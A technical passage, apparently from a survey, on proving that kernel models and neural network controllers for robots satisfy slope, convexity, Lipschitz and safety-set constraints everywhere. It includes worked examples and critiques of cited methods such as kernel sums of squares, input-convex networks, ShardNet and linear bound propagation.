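Kernel sums of squares replace the monomials with kernel functions, so the method is not limited to polynomials. Only one of its two versions gives a proof that the constraints hold at every point.

In the first, the learned function is itself a kernel sum of squares, so it is non-negative everywhere by construction. This is of limited use for derivative bounds. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó point out that for the robot arm, the derivative has to be non-negative, not the function.

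The second version uses a sum of squares as a constraint. Groudiev and colleagues apply it to minimisation problems in robotics. Given a cost $J$ that a simulator can evaluate but nobody can write down, the program looks for the largest number $c$ for which $J(x) - c$ is a kernel sum of squares. If the identity held everywhere, $c$ would be a proven lower limit on the cost. The program, however, can impose it only at $N$ samples:

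$$J(x_i) - c = \Phi_i^\top B\,\Phi_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N,$$

where $B$ has no negative eigenvalues and the vectors $\Phi_i$ come from the kernel. Between the samples the two sides can drift apart. Groudiev and colleagues show that they do so badly when the kernel's width and the penalty on $B$ are poorly chosen, and they calibrate both on separate data. This matters little for their purpose, which is to find a good starting point for a local solver. *Global Sampling-Based Trajectory Optimization for Contact-Rich Manipulation via KernelSOS* (2026) gives a condition under which $c$ is a valid lower limit: $J - c$ must belong to the chosen kernel space. Finitely many runs of a simulator cannot confirm that.

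Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó tried the second version on the robot arm. With four inputs and 16 centres, it took 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for the tightening. Its violation was 0.042, no better than the 0.039 without any constraint. In all larger runs, the solver ran out of memory or failed to converge. They report that standard semidefinite solvers struggle with more than about 250 constraints of this type, whereas the tightened problem with six inputs had 4,097.

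For sufficiently smooth problems, the error of kernel sums of squares shrinks faster than that of the tightening as centres are added. The theoretical error of the tightening shrinks like $M^{-1/d}$, where $M$ is the number of centres and $d$ the number of inputs, so halving it with six inputs takes 64 times as many centres. The corresponding rate for kernel sums of squares is $M^{-s/d}$, where $s$ depends on the smoothness of the problem. With six inputs and $s = 6$, halving the error takes twice as many centres. However, the constant in front of this rate grows exponentially with $d$, and the error can go in either direction, so a solution computed with finitely many centres may still violate the constraint.

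| Method | What it proves | Where it holds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order cone tightening | Linear constraints on a kernel model's values and derivatives | Everywhere in the covered region | Cone program; number of centres explodes with the inputs |
| Polynomial sum of squares | Non-negativity of a polynomial | Whole space, or a set given by polynomial inequalities | Semidefinite program; grows quickly with inputs and degree |
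| Kernel sum of squares as the model | Non-negative values only | Whole space | Semidefinite program |
| Kernel sum of squares as a constraint | An identity at the samples | Samples only; elsewhere in the limit | Semidefinite program; cubic in the samples |

### Recent control work mostly constrains points

Kernel methods have become popular for computing controllers and certificates when the dynamics are known. Much of this work concerns the *optimal value function* $V^*(x)$, the lowest possible cost of bringing the robot from state $x$ to its goal. The best command depends on the gradient of $V^*$, so errors in the derivatives lead to errors in the controller. $V^*$ satisfies a differential equation called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, and a program can fit a kernel model to that equation at chosen points, called collocation points.

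*Recovery of the optimal control value function in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Ehring, Azmi and Haasdonk, 2025) does this for problems with up to 50 state variables. It proves that the kernel model converges to $V^*$ as the points become dense. The convergence holds on the whole region if $V^*$ is analytic, and otherwise near the goal. The result does not bound the error between the points of a finite set. *Convergence of an algorithm for constructing Lyapunov functions for switched systems* (2026) has a similar result for robots and machines that switch between several modes of motion.

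Hamzi and Vaidya (2026), in *Kernel-Based LMI Approaches to Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation*, turn the equation into a matrix inequality that is linear in the kernel weights. Their program imposes the inequality at the collocation points, but their theorems on cost and stability assume it holds throughout a region or a neighbourhood of the goal. To judge the difference, they measure the largest residual, the amount by which the equation fails. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state test system, the largest residual was about 2.62, but the controller's cost was within 0.42% of the best that any method achieved.

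That measurement is better evidence than the cost theorem, which has an inequality reversed. According to the theorem, if a kernel model $\hat V$ satisfies the matrix inequality exactly, then $\hat V(x_0)$ is an upper bound on the controller's cost from the starting state $x_0$. For the system $\dot x = -x + u$ with running cost $x^2 + \tfrac12u^2$, the function $\hat V = 0$ meets all the theorem's conditions and gives the command $u=0$. The cost is then $x_0^2/2$, but the theorem's upper bound is zero. If the matrix inequality holds everywhere, it proves a *lower* bound on the cost.

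*Adaptive Constraint Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Methods in Constrained Optimization* (2026) similarly builds a barrier function for a simple car model from radial basis functions, kernels that depend only on the distance between points. It evaluates the result by the largest constraint violation, averaged over 100 runs of the optimiser. A barrier function's inequality must hold at every state in its domain, so a falling violation is encouraging but not sufficient.

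Two approaches deal with the space between the points. *Error Bounds for a Kernel-Based Constrained Optimal Smoothing Approximation* (2024) uses the kernel to choose values on a grid and interpolates between them with functions that are linear in each input separately. With one input, this means connecting neighbouring values with straight lines. If each of the 21 speeds is 0 to 0.15 m/s higher than the one before, every slope lies between 0 and 1.5, and no margin is needed. However, the curve has a kink at each grid point, so it has no curvature bound.

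The other approach adds a separate proof after the fit. *Kernel Methods for the Construction of Certified Lyapunov Functions* (Giesl, Hafstein and colleagues, 2026) first computes a Lyapunov function from collocation points. It proves that the error in the function's rate of change is at most a constant times a power of the *fill distance*, the largest distance from any state to the nearest collocation point. Adding points will therefore eventually make the error small enough, but the constant depends on the unknown solution, so the user cannot use this bound to decide when to stop. The paper therefore verifies the conditions between collocation points with continuous piecewise affine functions, which are linear on each cell of a mesh. The examples are small benchmark systems such as the Duffing oscillator, which has two state variables.

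## Neural networks whose structure fixes their shape

Some neural networks satisfy a shape constraint everywhere without the cover that kernel models need, because their layers can represent only functions with the required shape. If $f_\theta$ is a network with trainable weights $\theta$, the guarantee has the form

$$P(f_\theta, x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } x .$$

The property holds from initialization to the end of training, even if training goes badly. It also holds outside the region covered by the training data.

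### Non-negative weights

The braking command $\beta(d,s)$ from the earlier example must never fall when the closing speed $s$ rises or the distance $d$ shrinks. If the network receives $-d$ instead of $d$, the requirement is that its output be non-decreasing in both inputs.

If every weight is non-negative and every activation is non-decreasing, as ReLU and tanh are, then every factor in the Jacobian $W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$ has only non-negative entries, and so does the product. The network is monotone even where ReLU is not differentiable, because each layer preserves order, meaning that if none of its inputs decrease, none of its outputs do. In $W_1$, only the columns for inputs that must be monotone have to be non-negative, and the other columns can have entries of any sign.

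Ordinary training would push some weights below zero. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes the usual way to prevent this, which is to store an unrestricted number for each weight and use its absolute value or square in the network.

Here is a network with two layers of weights:

$$\beta(d,s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - d + 1) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5s - 2d + 1).$$

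At 1 m and 1 m/s it commands a deceleration of 1 m/s², and at 0.5 m and 1.6 m/s it commands 2.5 m/s². Away from the kinks, each neuron is either active or not, so only four pairs of slopes are possible:

| Active neurons | $\partial\beta/\partial d$ | $\partial\beta/\partial s$ |
|---|---|---|
| both | −2 | 1.25 |
| first only | −1 | 1 |
| second only | −1 | 0.25 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

All of them have the right sign. The sign argument covers every combination, even in a network with thousands of neurons, which has far too many to list.

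### Why ReLU makes monotone networks convex

A real brake levels off when it reaches its limit. The network above cannot reproduce this, and neither can any larger ReLU network with non-negative weights. ReLU is convex and non-decreasing, so applying it to a convex function gives another convex function, as does adding convex functions with non-negative weights. Every output is therefore convex, so once the command starts to rise in some direction, it keeps rising at least as steeply.

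The speed ramp from the opening section shows how much accuracy this costs. The ramp is 0 up to 0.5 m, rises to 1 m/s at 1.5 m and stays there. Suppose a convex function $f$ is never more than $e$ away from it. Since 1.5 lies two thirds of the way from 0.5 to 2, convexity gives

$$1 - e \ \le\ f(1.5) \ \le\ \tfrac13 f(0.5) + \tfrac23 f(2) \ \le\ \tfrac13 e + \tfrac23(1+e),$$

so $e \ge 1/6$. However long it trains, the network will be wrong by at least 0.17 m/s somewhere.

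Designers long avoided this by using bounded activations such as tanh. Sartor and colleagues object that these slow down training, because their gradients vanish where the curve is flat, and that the resulting network can represent only bounded functions. Their alternative is to alternate ReLU, which is flat on the left, with its mirror image $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = \min(z,0)$, which is flat on the right. This reproduces the ramp exactly:

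$$v(d) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\min(d - 1.5,\ 0) + 1\big).$$

The way a function is written can affect how easy it is to prove its properties. A simple verifier could not prove that the slope of the ramp is never negative in the earlier form, which had a weight of −1. In the new form, all the weights are 1 and the slope is a product of two numbers between 0 and 1, so the same verifier would succeed.

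Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers of this alternating kind can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points. ReLU alone can also do this if all weights are non-positive and the network has at least four layers, because two sign changes in a row cancel. For example, the ramp equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(d-0.5))$.

Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) show in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* that a monotone network can need many more neurons than an unrestricted one to approximate the same monotone function.

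### Input-convex networks

Sometimes convexity is the aim. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, introduced a design that guarantees it without forcing the function to be monotone. In the notation of Park and Kim (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions*, the layers are

$$z_{k+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_k z_k + U_k x + b_k), \qquad f(x) = c^\top z_L + a^\top x + \beta_0,$$

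with $z_0 = 0$. The entries of $W_k$ and $c$ must be non-negative. The matrices $U_k$, which feed the original input into every layer, can have any sign, and so can $a$.

The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose every entry of $z_k$ is a convex function of $x$. Then every entry of $W_k z_k$ is convex because the weights are non-negative, and adding the linear part $U_k x + b_k$ keeps it convex. Applying ReLU also keeps it convex, so every entry of $z_{k+1}$ is convex. The output is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights, plus a linear function, so it is convex too.

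With one input and one neuron per layer, for example,

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \qquad f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - 3x + 1) + 2x - 1$$

is the largest of the three lines $-x$, $x$ and $2x-1$. The weight on $z_1$ is 1, while the direct weight −3 lets the function fall before it rises. The construction applies the identity $\max(u,v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)+v$ twice. Park and Kim show that it works for any number of pieces.

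*Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (2018) proves that input-convex networks can approximate every Lipschitz convex function on a bounded closed region to any desired accuracy. Accuracy becomes harder to achieve as inputs are added, though. For smooth convex functions, Park and Kim prove that the smallest worst-case error achievable with $m$ linear pieces shrinks like $m^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and the error includes the gradient, averaged over the region. With six inputs, halving the error takes 64 times as many pieces, the same factor as for the kernel tightening. A coarse kernel cover can make the constrained problem unsolvable, but a small input-convex network only loses accuracy.

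Small changes to the design give other shapes. Negating an input-convex network makes it concave, which is the right shape for the speed command of a robot that brakes harder at close range. Subtracting $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|x\|^2$ from an input-convex network gives a function whose second derivatives never fall below $-\rho$, which is the lower half of a curvature bound. *CDiNN* (2021) describes networks that are convex in some inputs and unrestricted in others. Park and Kim also handle quasi-convexity, which the linear inequality for kernel models could not express. Their network takes the largest of several monotone functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs.

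### Limiting the slope of every layer

A Lipschitz bound follows from a product. ReLU and tanh never stretch the distance between two values, and a matrix $W$ stretches a vector by at most its largest singular value $\|W\|$. When functions are chained, their Lipschitz constants multiply, as *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) spells out, so

$$L \ \le\ \|W_1\|\cdot\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_n\| .$$

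Spectral normalisation, the rescaling that Neural Lander used, turns this into a fixed bound. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies it to the controller of a walking humanoid, dividing each matrix by its largest singular value. Programs often estimate this value with an iteration that approaches it from below, so the bound can be slightly too low, and a certificate needs an upper limit on the value instead.

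Another option is to build matrices that cannot lengthen any vector. For any square matrix $V$, let $A = V - V^\top$. Then $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ is a rotation, so its largest singular value is exactly 1 however training changes $V$.

The braking network's two matrices have norms of 2.42 and 1.12, so their product is 2.71. The network's steepest gradient has length 2.36. After spectral normalisation, the proven limit is 1 and the steepest gradient is 0.87, 13% below it. The product is a looser bound for the original speed ramp, where it is 2 and the true constant is 1. In the alternating form, both are 1. "Convex relaxations that bound a network's derivatives" covers tighter limits for networks that have already been trained.

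A Lipschitz network can also provide a two-sided slope bound. The balancing robot that updates its command ten times a second needed a slope between about −20 and −1. Let $g$ be any network with Lipschitz constant 1 and set

$$u(x) = -10.5\,x + 9\,\big(g(x) - g(0)\big).$$

The slope then lies between −19.5 and −1.5 and $u(0)=0$, whatever the weights of $g$. Each update multiplies the gap between two trajectories by at most 0.95, so the robot returns to upright even if $g$ is completely untrained. (This still assumes motors without limits.)

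A global bound applies everywhere, including where the task calls for a sharp reaction. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that such a bound can rule out the optimal controller. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) estimated Lipschitz constants for controllers trained on several manipulation tasks. The averages ranged from 0.2 to 1.3 on a task called Push-T, but from 11 to 15 on a kitchen task. A limit of 2 would have hurt performance little on Push-T but probably a great deal on the kitchen task. The true constants may be higher than these estimates.

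### Penalties, and a better penalty

Many robotics papers that mention Lipschitz constraints use a penalty instead. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes L2C2, which starts from a separate Lipschitz limit for every small neighbourhood of states. The right limits are unknown, so the method adds a term to the training objective that discourages large changes in the command between a state and randomly chosen neighbours. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that constraints on randomised controllers are often gradient penalties. Such methods can reduce jitter without changing the network's structure, but they don't guarantee a limit on the trained controller's slope.

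Penalties also have a practical weakness, which Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon call constraint drift in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026). A penalty on negative slopes has zero value and zero gradient wherever the slope is already positive, so it does not prevent the next training step from pushing the slope below zero again.

Their remedy is to train a second network $s_\phi$ alongside the first. Its output layer computes $\varepsilon + (\cdot)^2$, so it is positive by construction. For a monotonicity constraint, training minimises the error on the data plus a multiple of

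$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_\theta'(x) - s_\phi(x))^2\big].$$

The first network's slope has a positive target at every sampled point, even where the slope is already positive. The second network is too small to match the slope exactly, which helps because the remaining mismatch keeps the corrective gradient from vanishing.

In the monotone test, each method had to fit a rising curve to 100 noisy measurements of a function that falls slightly in the middle. Training checked the slope at 200 points, and evaluation checked it at 10,000. Each method ran with 100 random seeds.

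| Method | Runs without a violation | Mean error on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 2 | 0.092 |
| Augmented Lagrangian (adaptive penalty) | 73 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variable | 100 | 0.096 |
| Monotone network | 100 | 0.085 |

This is strong evidence that the method works on this problem, but it is not a proof for any of the 100 curves. The covering argument could supply one. Every point is within about 0.0001 of an evaluation point, so a smallest measured slope of 0.001 and a proven curvature limit of 10 would be enough. Wiedemann and colleagues did not compute such a limit. They say feasibility is not certified off the grid, and they recommend built-in constraints where a suitable architecture exists.

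The monotone network even had the lower error in this test, but the slack variable had the lower error when the main network used sine activations (0.071 against 0.081). The slack variable's main attractions are that flexibility and its ability to handle any constraint one can compute, including those that no known architecture enforces.

Samples cover the input region more sparsely as the number of inputs grows. In a convexity test, every run with two inputs passed, some failed with three, and all failed with four and five. An input-convex network passed by construction but fitted the data less well. Drift requires a competing objective, so it could not occur on a small barrier-function problem with no data to fit. On that problem, an ordinary penalty succeeded within about 2,000 steps, while the slack method worked for only three of the network widths tried.

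### Constraining the command instead of its slope

The architectures so far fix slopes and curvature. Other designs fix the set of commands that a network can issue, and the two kinds of guarantee are easy to mix up. Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, built a controller whose command always lies in a safe set that depends on the current state. The set may consist of several separate polyhedra, that is, regions with flat sides. This matters when a robot may pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not through the middle. For each state, the controller works as follows:

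1. An ordinary network proposes a command.
2. If the command lies in one of the polyhedra, it goes through unchanged.
3. Otherwise a second network estimates the distance to each polyhedron, and the program discards any that are empty at this state.
4. An optimiser moves the command to the closest point of the polyhedron with the smallest estimated distance.

Chung and Kousik prove that the final command is in the safe set for all weights of both networks, provided that at least one polyhedron is non-empty at every state. If the second network is badly trained, it may select a distant polyhedron, but that polyhedron will still be safe.

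The theorem places no limit on the slope. Suppose the steering command must be at most −1 or at least 1, and the first network outputs $u = x$. If the second network moves this output to the nearest allowed value, the final command is −1 just to the left of $x=0$ and 1 just to the right, so it is safe everywhere but has no Lipschitz constant.

Keeping the command in a set makes the robot safe only if the set is chosen correctly. Chung and Kousik compute this set of commands from the dynamics, which must be piecewise linear, and a set of states that the robot can always stay inside using some available command. They call this assumption non-trivial and say it limits them to simple systems in practice.

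The ShardNet tests all used a double integrator, a point mass with a position and a velocity. In one test, the controller had to imitate a simple feedback law without leaving a safe region made of two polyhedra. A controller trained without restrictions reached an error of 0.000008 but left the region. An existing repair method made the controller safe, with an error of 0.8. ShardNet was safe throughout and reached an error of 0.3.

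In another test, a learned value function defined the safe states. With a formally verified function, none of 3,000 simulated ten-step runs broke a constraint. With an unverified one, 0.67% of runs did, and another 0.17% reached a state where the controller had no safe command to return. The layer passes on any errors in the safe set. It must also solve an optimisation problem whenever the proposed command is unsafe, which could be difficult on a flight board that updates its motors 650 times a second.

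### A barrier certificate from box corners

Monotone networks have another use, as certificates for systems whose dynamics are monotone themselves. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, consider a system $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ that they can run in a simulator but whose formula they treat as unknown. It is monotone if

$$x \le y \ \text{ and } \ u \le v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x,u) \le f(y,v),$$

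where $\le$ applies to every entry. For smooth $f$ on convex sets of states and inputs, this means that no partial derivative is negative. The unsafe set must be *upper-closed*: if a state is unsafe, so is every state that is at least as high in all variables. Overheating and traffic congestion have this form.

Their barrier function $B$ has the opposite sign to $h$ earlier, so it is low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe. With thresholds $\gamma \le \delta < \eta$, the conditions are

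$$B \le \gamma \text{ on the starting set}, \qquad B \ge \eta \text{ on the unsafe set}, \qquad B(x) \le \delta \Rightarrow B(f(x,u)) \le \delta .$$

If $u$ is a disturbance, the last condition must hold for every $u$. If $u$ is a command, some $u$ has to satisfy it.

The main theorem is that a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set is safe if and only if it has a *monotone* barrier function. A barrier function implies safety by the usual argument. The converse uses the set of all reachable states and all states below them. A function $B$ that is low on this set and high elsewhere is monotone. If the system is safe, the set contains no unsafe state, because a reachable state above an unsafe one would also be unsafe. No step leaves the set, because if $x$ lies below a reachable $y$, then $f(x,u)$ lies below $f(y,u)$, which is also reachable. Restricting the search to monotone networks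 therefore does not, in principle, rule out certifying any safe system of this kind.

Monotonicity also reduces the proof to finitely many checks. Cover the states with boxes, each with a lowest corner $\underline{x}$ and a highest corner $\bar{x}$. It is enough to check the starting boxes at $\bar{x}$, the unsafe boxes at $\underline{x}$, and for every box

$$B(\underline{x}) \le \delta \ \Rightarrow\ B(f(\bar{x}, \bar{u})) \le \delta ,$$

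where $\bar u$ is the largest disturbance. For any $x$ in the box with $B(x) \le \delta$, the lowest corner also has $B \le \delta$, so the check applies, and $B(f(x,u)) \le B(f(\bar x,\bar u)) \le \delta$. Order takes over the role of the Lipschitz constant in the covering argument, and no margin is needed.

Suppose a robot motor's temperature above its surroundings follows $T_{t+1} = 0.9\,T_t + u_t$, with heating $u$ between 0 and 5 °C per step. The temperature starts between 0 and 20 °C and must stay below 80 °C. Let $B(T) = T$, $\gamma = 20$, $\delta = 78$ and $\eta = 80$, with boxes from 0 to 80 and from 80 to 100. The lower box requires one simulated step, from 80 °C at full heating, which ends at 77 °C, below $\delta$. The upper box requires none because its lowest corner is above $\delta$. The motor's temperature therefore never reaches 80 °C.

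For harder problems, Alavi and colleagues train a *Max-Monotone Network* to serve as $B$. It computes the largest state variable and the maxima of several weighted sums with non-negative weights, sends each through a small monotone network and returns the smallest result. Taking the minimum allows the network to represent non-convex functions. The training loss sums the squared violations at the corners. If the loss reaches zero, the certificate is proved, because monotonicity extends each check to a whole box. A training penalty on an ordinary network could not guarantee this monotonicity.

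The check can fail on coarse boxes even when the system is safe. The method then refines the boxes or looks $K$ steps ahead instead of one. In an example with two road segments, four boxes were enough with $K = 100$, while $K = 1$ required 103,000 boxes.

### How hard were the 13,659 dimensions?

The largest experiments ran on a laptop:

| System | States | $K$ | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
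| Coupled oscillators on a power-grid layout | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 min |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 min |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 1 min |
| Ribosome flow (a model of protein production) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 h |

Two existing methods that do not exploit monotonicity solved none of these. On the population model, they failed to converge within 12 hours even with three states.

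The cost theorem guarantees that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with the number of states $n$ if the numbers of boxes do not depend on $n$. The benchmarks do not quite meet this condition, because a state is unsafe when at least one variable is too high, and a useful cover of the unsafe set needs one box per variable. Every reported query count equals $n + 3K + 1$, which is still linear in $n$ for fixed $K$. But $K$ was not fixed for the ribosome model, which used five look-ahead steps per state variable at both sizes tested.

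The two headline problems are also much easier than their size suggests. In the oscillator network, every phase starts between 0 and π/16 and must stay below π/8. If all phases equal π/16 and all commands are zero, the phases stay constant, because the coupling depends only on phase differences. By monotonicity, phases that start at or below π/16 never rise above it under zero commands, so a controller that always outputs zero is safe.

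One simulated step is enough to show that the traffic network is safe. If all 1,000 densities start at 20, half the unsafe threshold of 40, and the inflow is the largest permitted, then after one step the first segment is at 18.1 and the others are still at 20. No density has risen, so by monotonicity densities that all start below 20 never exceed 20. In the experiments they all start below 5, so they never reach the threshold. The experiments therefore show that the training procedure runs at this scale and that knowing a system is monotone helps a great deal, but they are weak evidence that the procedure can find certificates that are hard to find by other means.

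The comparison of architectures has a similar weakness. The Max-Monotone Network certified the traffic and population models in minutes, while neither a network with non-negative weights nor an older min–max design could certify either model within 12 hours. But the unsafe sets in these problems are defined by the largest state variable, which the Max-Monotone Network receives as a ready-made feature.

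### Do robots qualify?

Some robot systems are monotone. Over a time step $\tau$, a cart with position $p$, velocity $w$ and thrust $u$ moves to position $p + \tau w$ and velocity $w + \tau u$, and none of the partial derivatives of these expressions is negative. The requirement "do not pass the wall" is upper-closed. Alavi and colleagues also mention protocols by which teams of robots agree on a common value.

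A spring or a hanging arm does not fit the pattern, because a higher position lowers the next velocity. Reversing the sign of a coordinate doesn't help, because it makes this derivative positive but also makes the effect of velocity on position negative. A balancing robot has a different problem. It can fall to either side, so its unsafe set includes both ends of the range and is not upper-closed.

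The method for finding a controller also requires the controller itself to be monotone, so its command may never fall as the state rises. But a controller that steers a robot back to its target must lower its command as the state rises. The proof only requires the closed loop $x \mapsto f(x, \pi(x))$ to be monotone. For the balancing robot with ten updates a second, that holds whenever the slope of the controller is at least about −10.5. A Lipschitz-bounded network could guarantee such a slope, but the networks in the study do not use this weaker condition.

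Alavi and colleagues reply to such objections that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. They give no figures for the cost, but a small example shows it. Let a two-state oscillation turn by 45° per step without growing or shrinking:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71\\ -0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The embedding tracks an upper and a lower limit for each state, so two variables become four. This has the advantage of making two-sided safety limits upper-closed. However, the gap between the limits follows the matrix of absolute values, in which every entry is 0.71, so a square box of possible states becomes 1.41 times as wide at every step. After eight steps, the true states have made one full turn and are back where they started, but the box is 16 times as wide. The four-variable system can then reach the unsafe set even though the robot never would, so the theorem's condition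 is still sufficient for safety but no longer necessary.

Constructing the embedding also requires the signs of the partial derivatives, or bounds on them, over the whole region, to separate increasing influences from decreasing ones. A simulator alone does not provide these.

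## Convex relaxations that bound a network's derivatives

Most trained networks have no shape constraints built in, but their weights are known, so a program can still bound their slopes over a whole box of inputs. It replaces each neuron with a simpler model that includes everything the neuron can do in that box, then finds the smallest and largest slopes the simplified network allows. These bounds hold at every point of the box, but they can be much wider than the true range of slopes.

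### Two tanh neurons

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

$$f(x) = 2\tanh(x) - \tanh(2x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1,$$

and suppose that its slope must never fall below −1. The slope is

$$f'(x) = 2\,s(x) - 2\,s(2x-1), \qquad s(z) = 1 - \tanh^2 z .$$

The function $s$ is the derivative of tanh. It is bell-shaped, peaking at 1 when $z=0$ and falling to 0.42 at $z=\pm1$.

*Interval arithmetic* evaluates a formula with ranges in place of numbers. To subtract $[c,d]$ from $[a,b]$, it takes the worst case at each end, which gives $[a-d,\ b-c]$. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and the largest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. Here $x$ runs from 0 to 1 and $2x-1$ from −1 to 1, so both values of $s$ lie between 0.42 and 1, and

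$$f'(x) \in [0.84,\ 2] - [0.84,\ 2] = [-1.16,\ 1.16] .$$

The upper limit is exact, because the slope is 1.16 at $x=0$. The lower limit is far below the true minimum, which is about −0.50, near $x=0.6$. The requirement therefore holds, but the intervals do not prove it.

A slope of −1.16 would require the first term to be at its smallest, which happens only at $x=1$, and the second at its largest, which happens only at $x=0.5$. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each term but ignores that both depend on the same $x$. For the same reason, it gives $x - x$ a range from −1 to 1 on this interval. In a deep network this looseness accumulates, because each layer's ranges are computed from those of the previous layer.

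### Lines instead of intervals

*Linear bound propagation* keeps part of this connection. It encloses each curve between two straight lines, one below it and one above, so the limits can still vary with $x$. In the example, with rounded numbers,

$$2\,s(x) \ \ge\ 2 - 1.16x, \qquad 2\,s(2x-1) \ \le\ 2.623 - 1.16x .$$

The first line joins the two ends of its curve. The second touches its curve near $x = 0.57$. When the program subtracts one from the other, $x$ cancels:

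$$f'(x) \ \ge\ (2 - 1.16x) - (2.623 - 1.16x) \ \approx\ -0.62 .$$

This proves that the slope never falls below −1. No other pair of lines gives a better bound, so the remaining gap to −0.50 comes from using a single line for each curve.

The result depends heavily on which lines the program picks. Vertovec and colleagues, who verify barrier functions this way, give both lines for a derivative the slope of the chord between its end points. The curve $2s(2x-1)$ has the same height at both ends, so its chord is flat and its upper line is the constant 2. The limit is then $2 - 1.16x - 2 = -1.16x$, which falls to −1.16 at $x=1$, no better than the limit from intervals. Tilting only the upper line recovers the −0.62. Some verifiers tune their lines automatically, including α-CROWN, part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, which tunes the lines around activation functions.

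A line on the wrong side of its curve would make the calculation unsound. For tanh on an interval that contains zero, Vertovec and colleagues print the tangent at the left end as the lower line. This is valid from −1 to 1, but from −0.1 to 3 the tangent reaches 2.97 at the right end, where tanh is only 0.995. The chord would be a valid lower line on that interval. Their verification results depend on their code, which may handle this case differently, but a program written from the printed formula could certify false properties.

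### Products of slopes

With more layers, slopes multiply. Let $y_i$ be the inputs to the activation functions of layer $i$. The Jacobian of that layer is

$$J^{(i)} = \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(y_i)\big)\,W^{(i)},$$

and the Jacobian of the whole network is the product $J^{(L)} \cdots J^{(2)} J^{(1)}$. Its entries are sums of products in which every factor changes with $x$. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, so linear bounds need another relaxation at this point.

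The *McCormick inequalities* provide it. Suppose that $p$ lies between $p_L$ and $p_U$, and $q$ between $q_L$ and $q_U$. Then $(p-p_L)(q-q_L)$ and $(p_U-p)(q_U-q)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying them out gives

$$pq \ \ge\ p_L\,q + q_L\,p - p_Lq_L, \qquad pq \ \ge\ p_U\,q + q_U\,p - p_Uq_U .$$

Two upper limits follow in the same way from $(p_U-p)(q-q_L)$ and $(p-p_L)(q_U-q)$. All four are linear in $p$ and $q$.

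Suppose one slope rises linearly from 0.42 to 1 across the box while another falls linearly from 1 to 0.42. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $0.42^2 \approx 0.18$ on their product. Because the two slopes sum to 1.42 everywhere in the box, the first inequality gives a lower bound of $0.42 \times 1.42 - 0.42^2 = 0.42$, which is the true minimum.

Vertovec and colleagues apply these inequalities to one pair of factors at a time, starting at the output. Let $A$ be the product of the Jacobians of all layers after layer $i$, for which the program already has linear bounds, and let $B = J^{(i)}$. One step of the recursion works as follows:

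1. An earlier forward pass has given a range for every entry of $y_i$, along with lines around $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ on that range. Multiplying the lines around $\sigma'$ by the weights gives linear bounds $\underline{B}(y_i) \le B \le \overline{B}(y_i)$. If a weight is negative, the upper and lower lines trade places.
2. The bounds on $A$ are linear in $y_{i+1}$. Since $y_{i+1} = W^{(i+1)}\sigma(y_i) + b^{(i+1)}$, the lines around $\sigma$ turn them into bounds $\underline{A}(y_i)$ and $\overline{A}(y_i)$ that are linear in $y_i$.
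3. The program takes a weighted average of the two lower McCormick inequalities for each product $A_{jp}B_{pk}$, with a weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1.
4. It replaces each remaining factor with its lower line where the coefficient is positive and its upper line where the coefficient is negative, and adds up the products.

With the superscripts $L$ and $U$ for the constant limits of an entry over the region, the coefficients are

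$$\mu = \eta A^L_{jp} + (1-\eta)A^U_{jp}, \qquad \nu = \eta B^L_{pk} + (1-\eta)B^U_{pk},$$

and the result is

$$(AB)_{jk} \ \ge\ \sum_p \Big[\mu^+\underline{B}_{pk} + \mu^-\overline{B}_{pk} + \nu^+\underline{A}_{jp} + \nu^-\overline{A}_{jp} - \eta A^L_{jp}B^L_{pk} - (1-\eta)A^U_{jp}B^U_{pk}\Big],$$

where $\mu^+ = \max(\mu,0)$ and $\mu^- = \min(\mu,0)$. The upper bound is analogous.

The right side is linear in $y_i$, so it can serve as the lower bound on $A$ in the next step, one layer closer to the input. After the step for the first layer, substituting $y_1 = W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}$ leaves a linear function of the robot's state. A linear function on a box or a simplex reaches its minimum at a corner, so the program only has to evaluate it at the corners. A barrier condition adds one more product, the gradient times the dynamics, which the same inequalities can bound.

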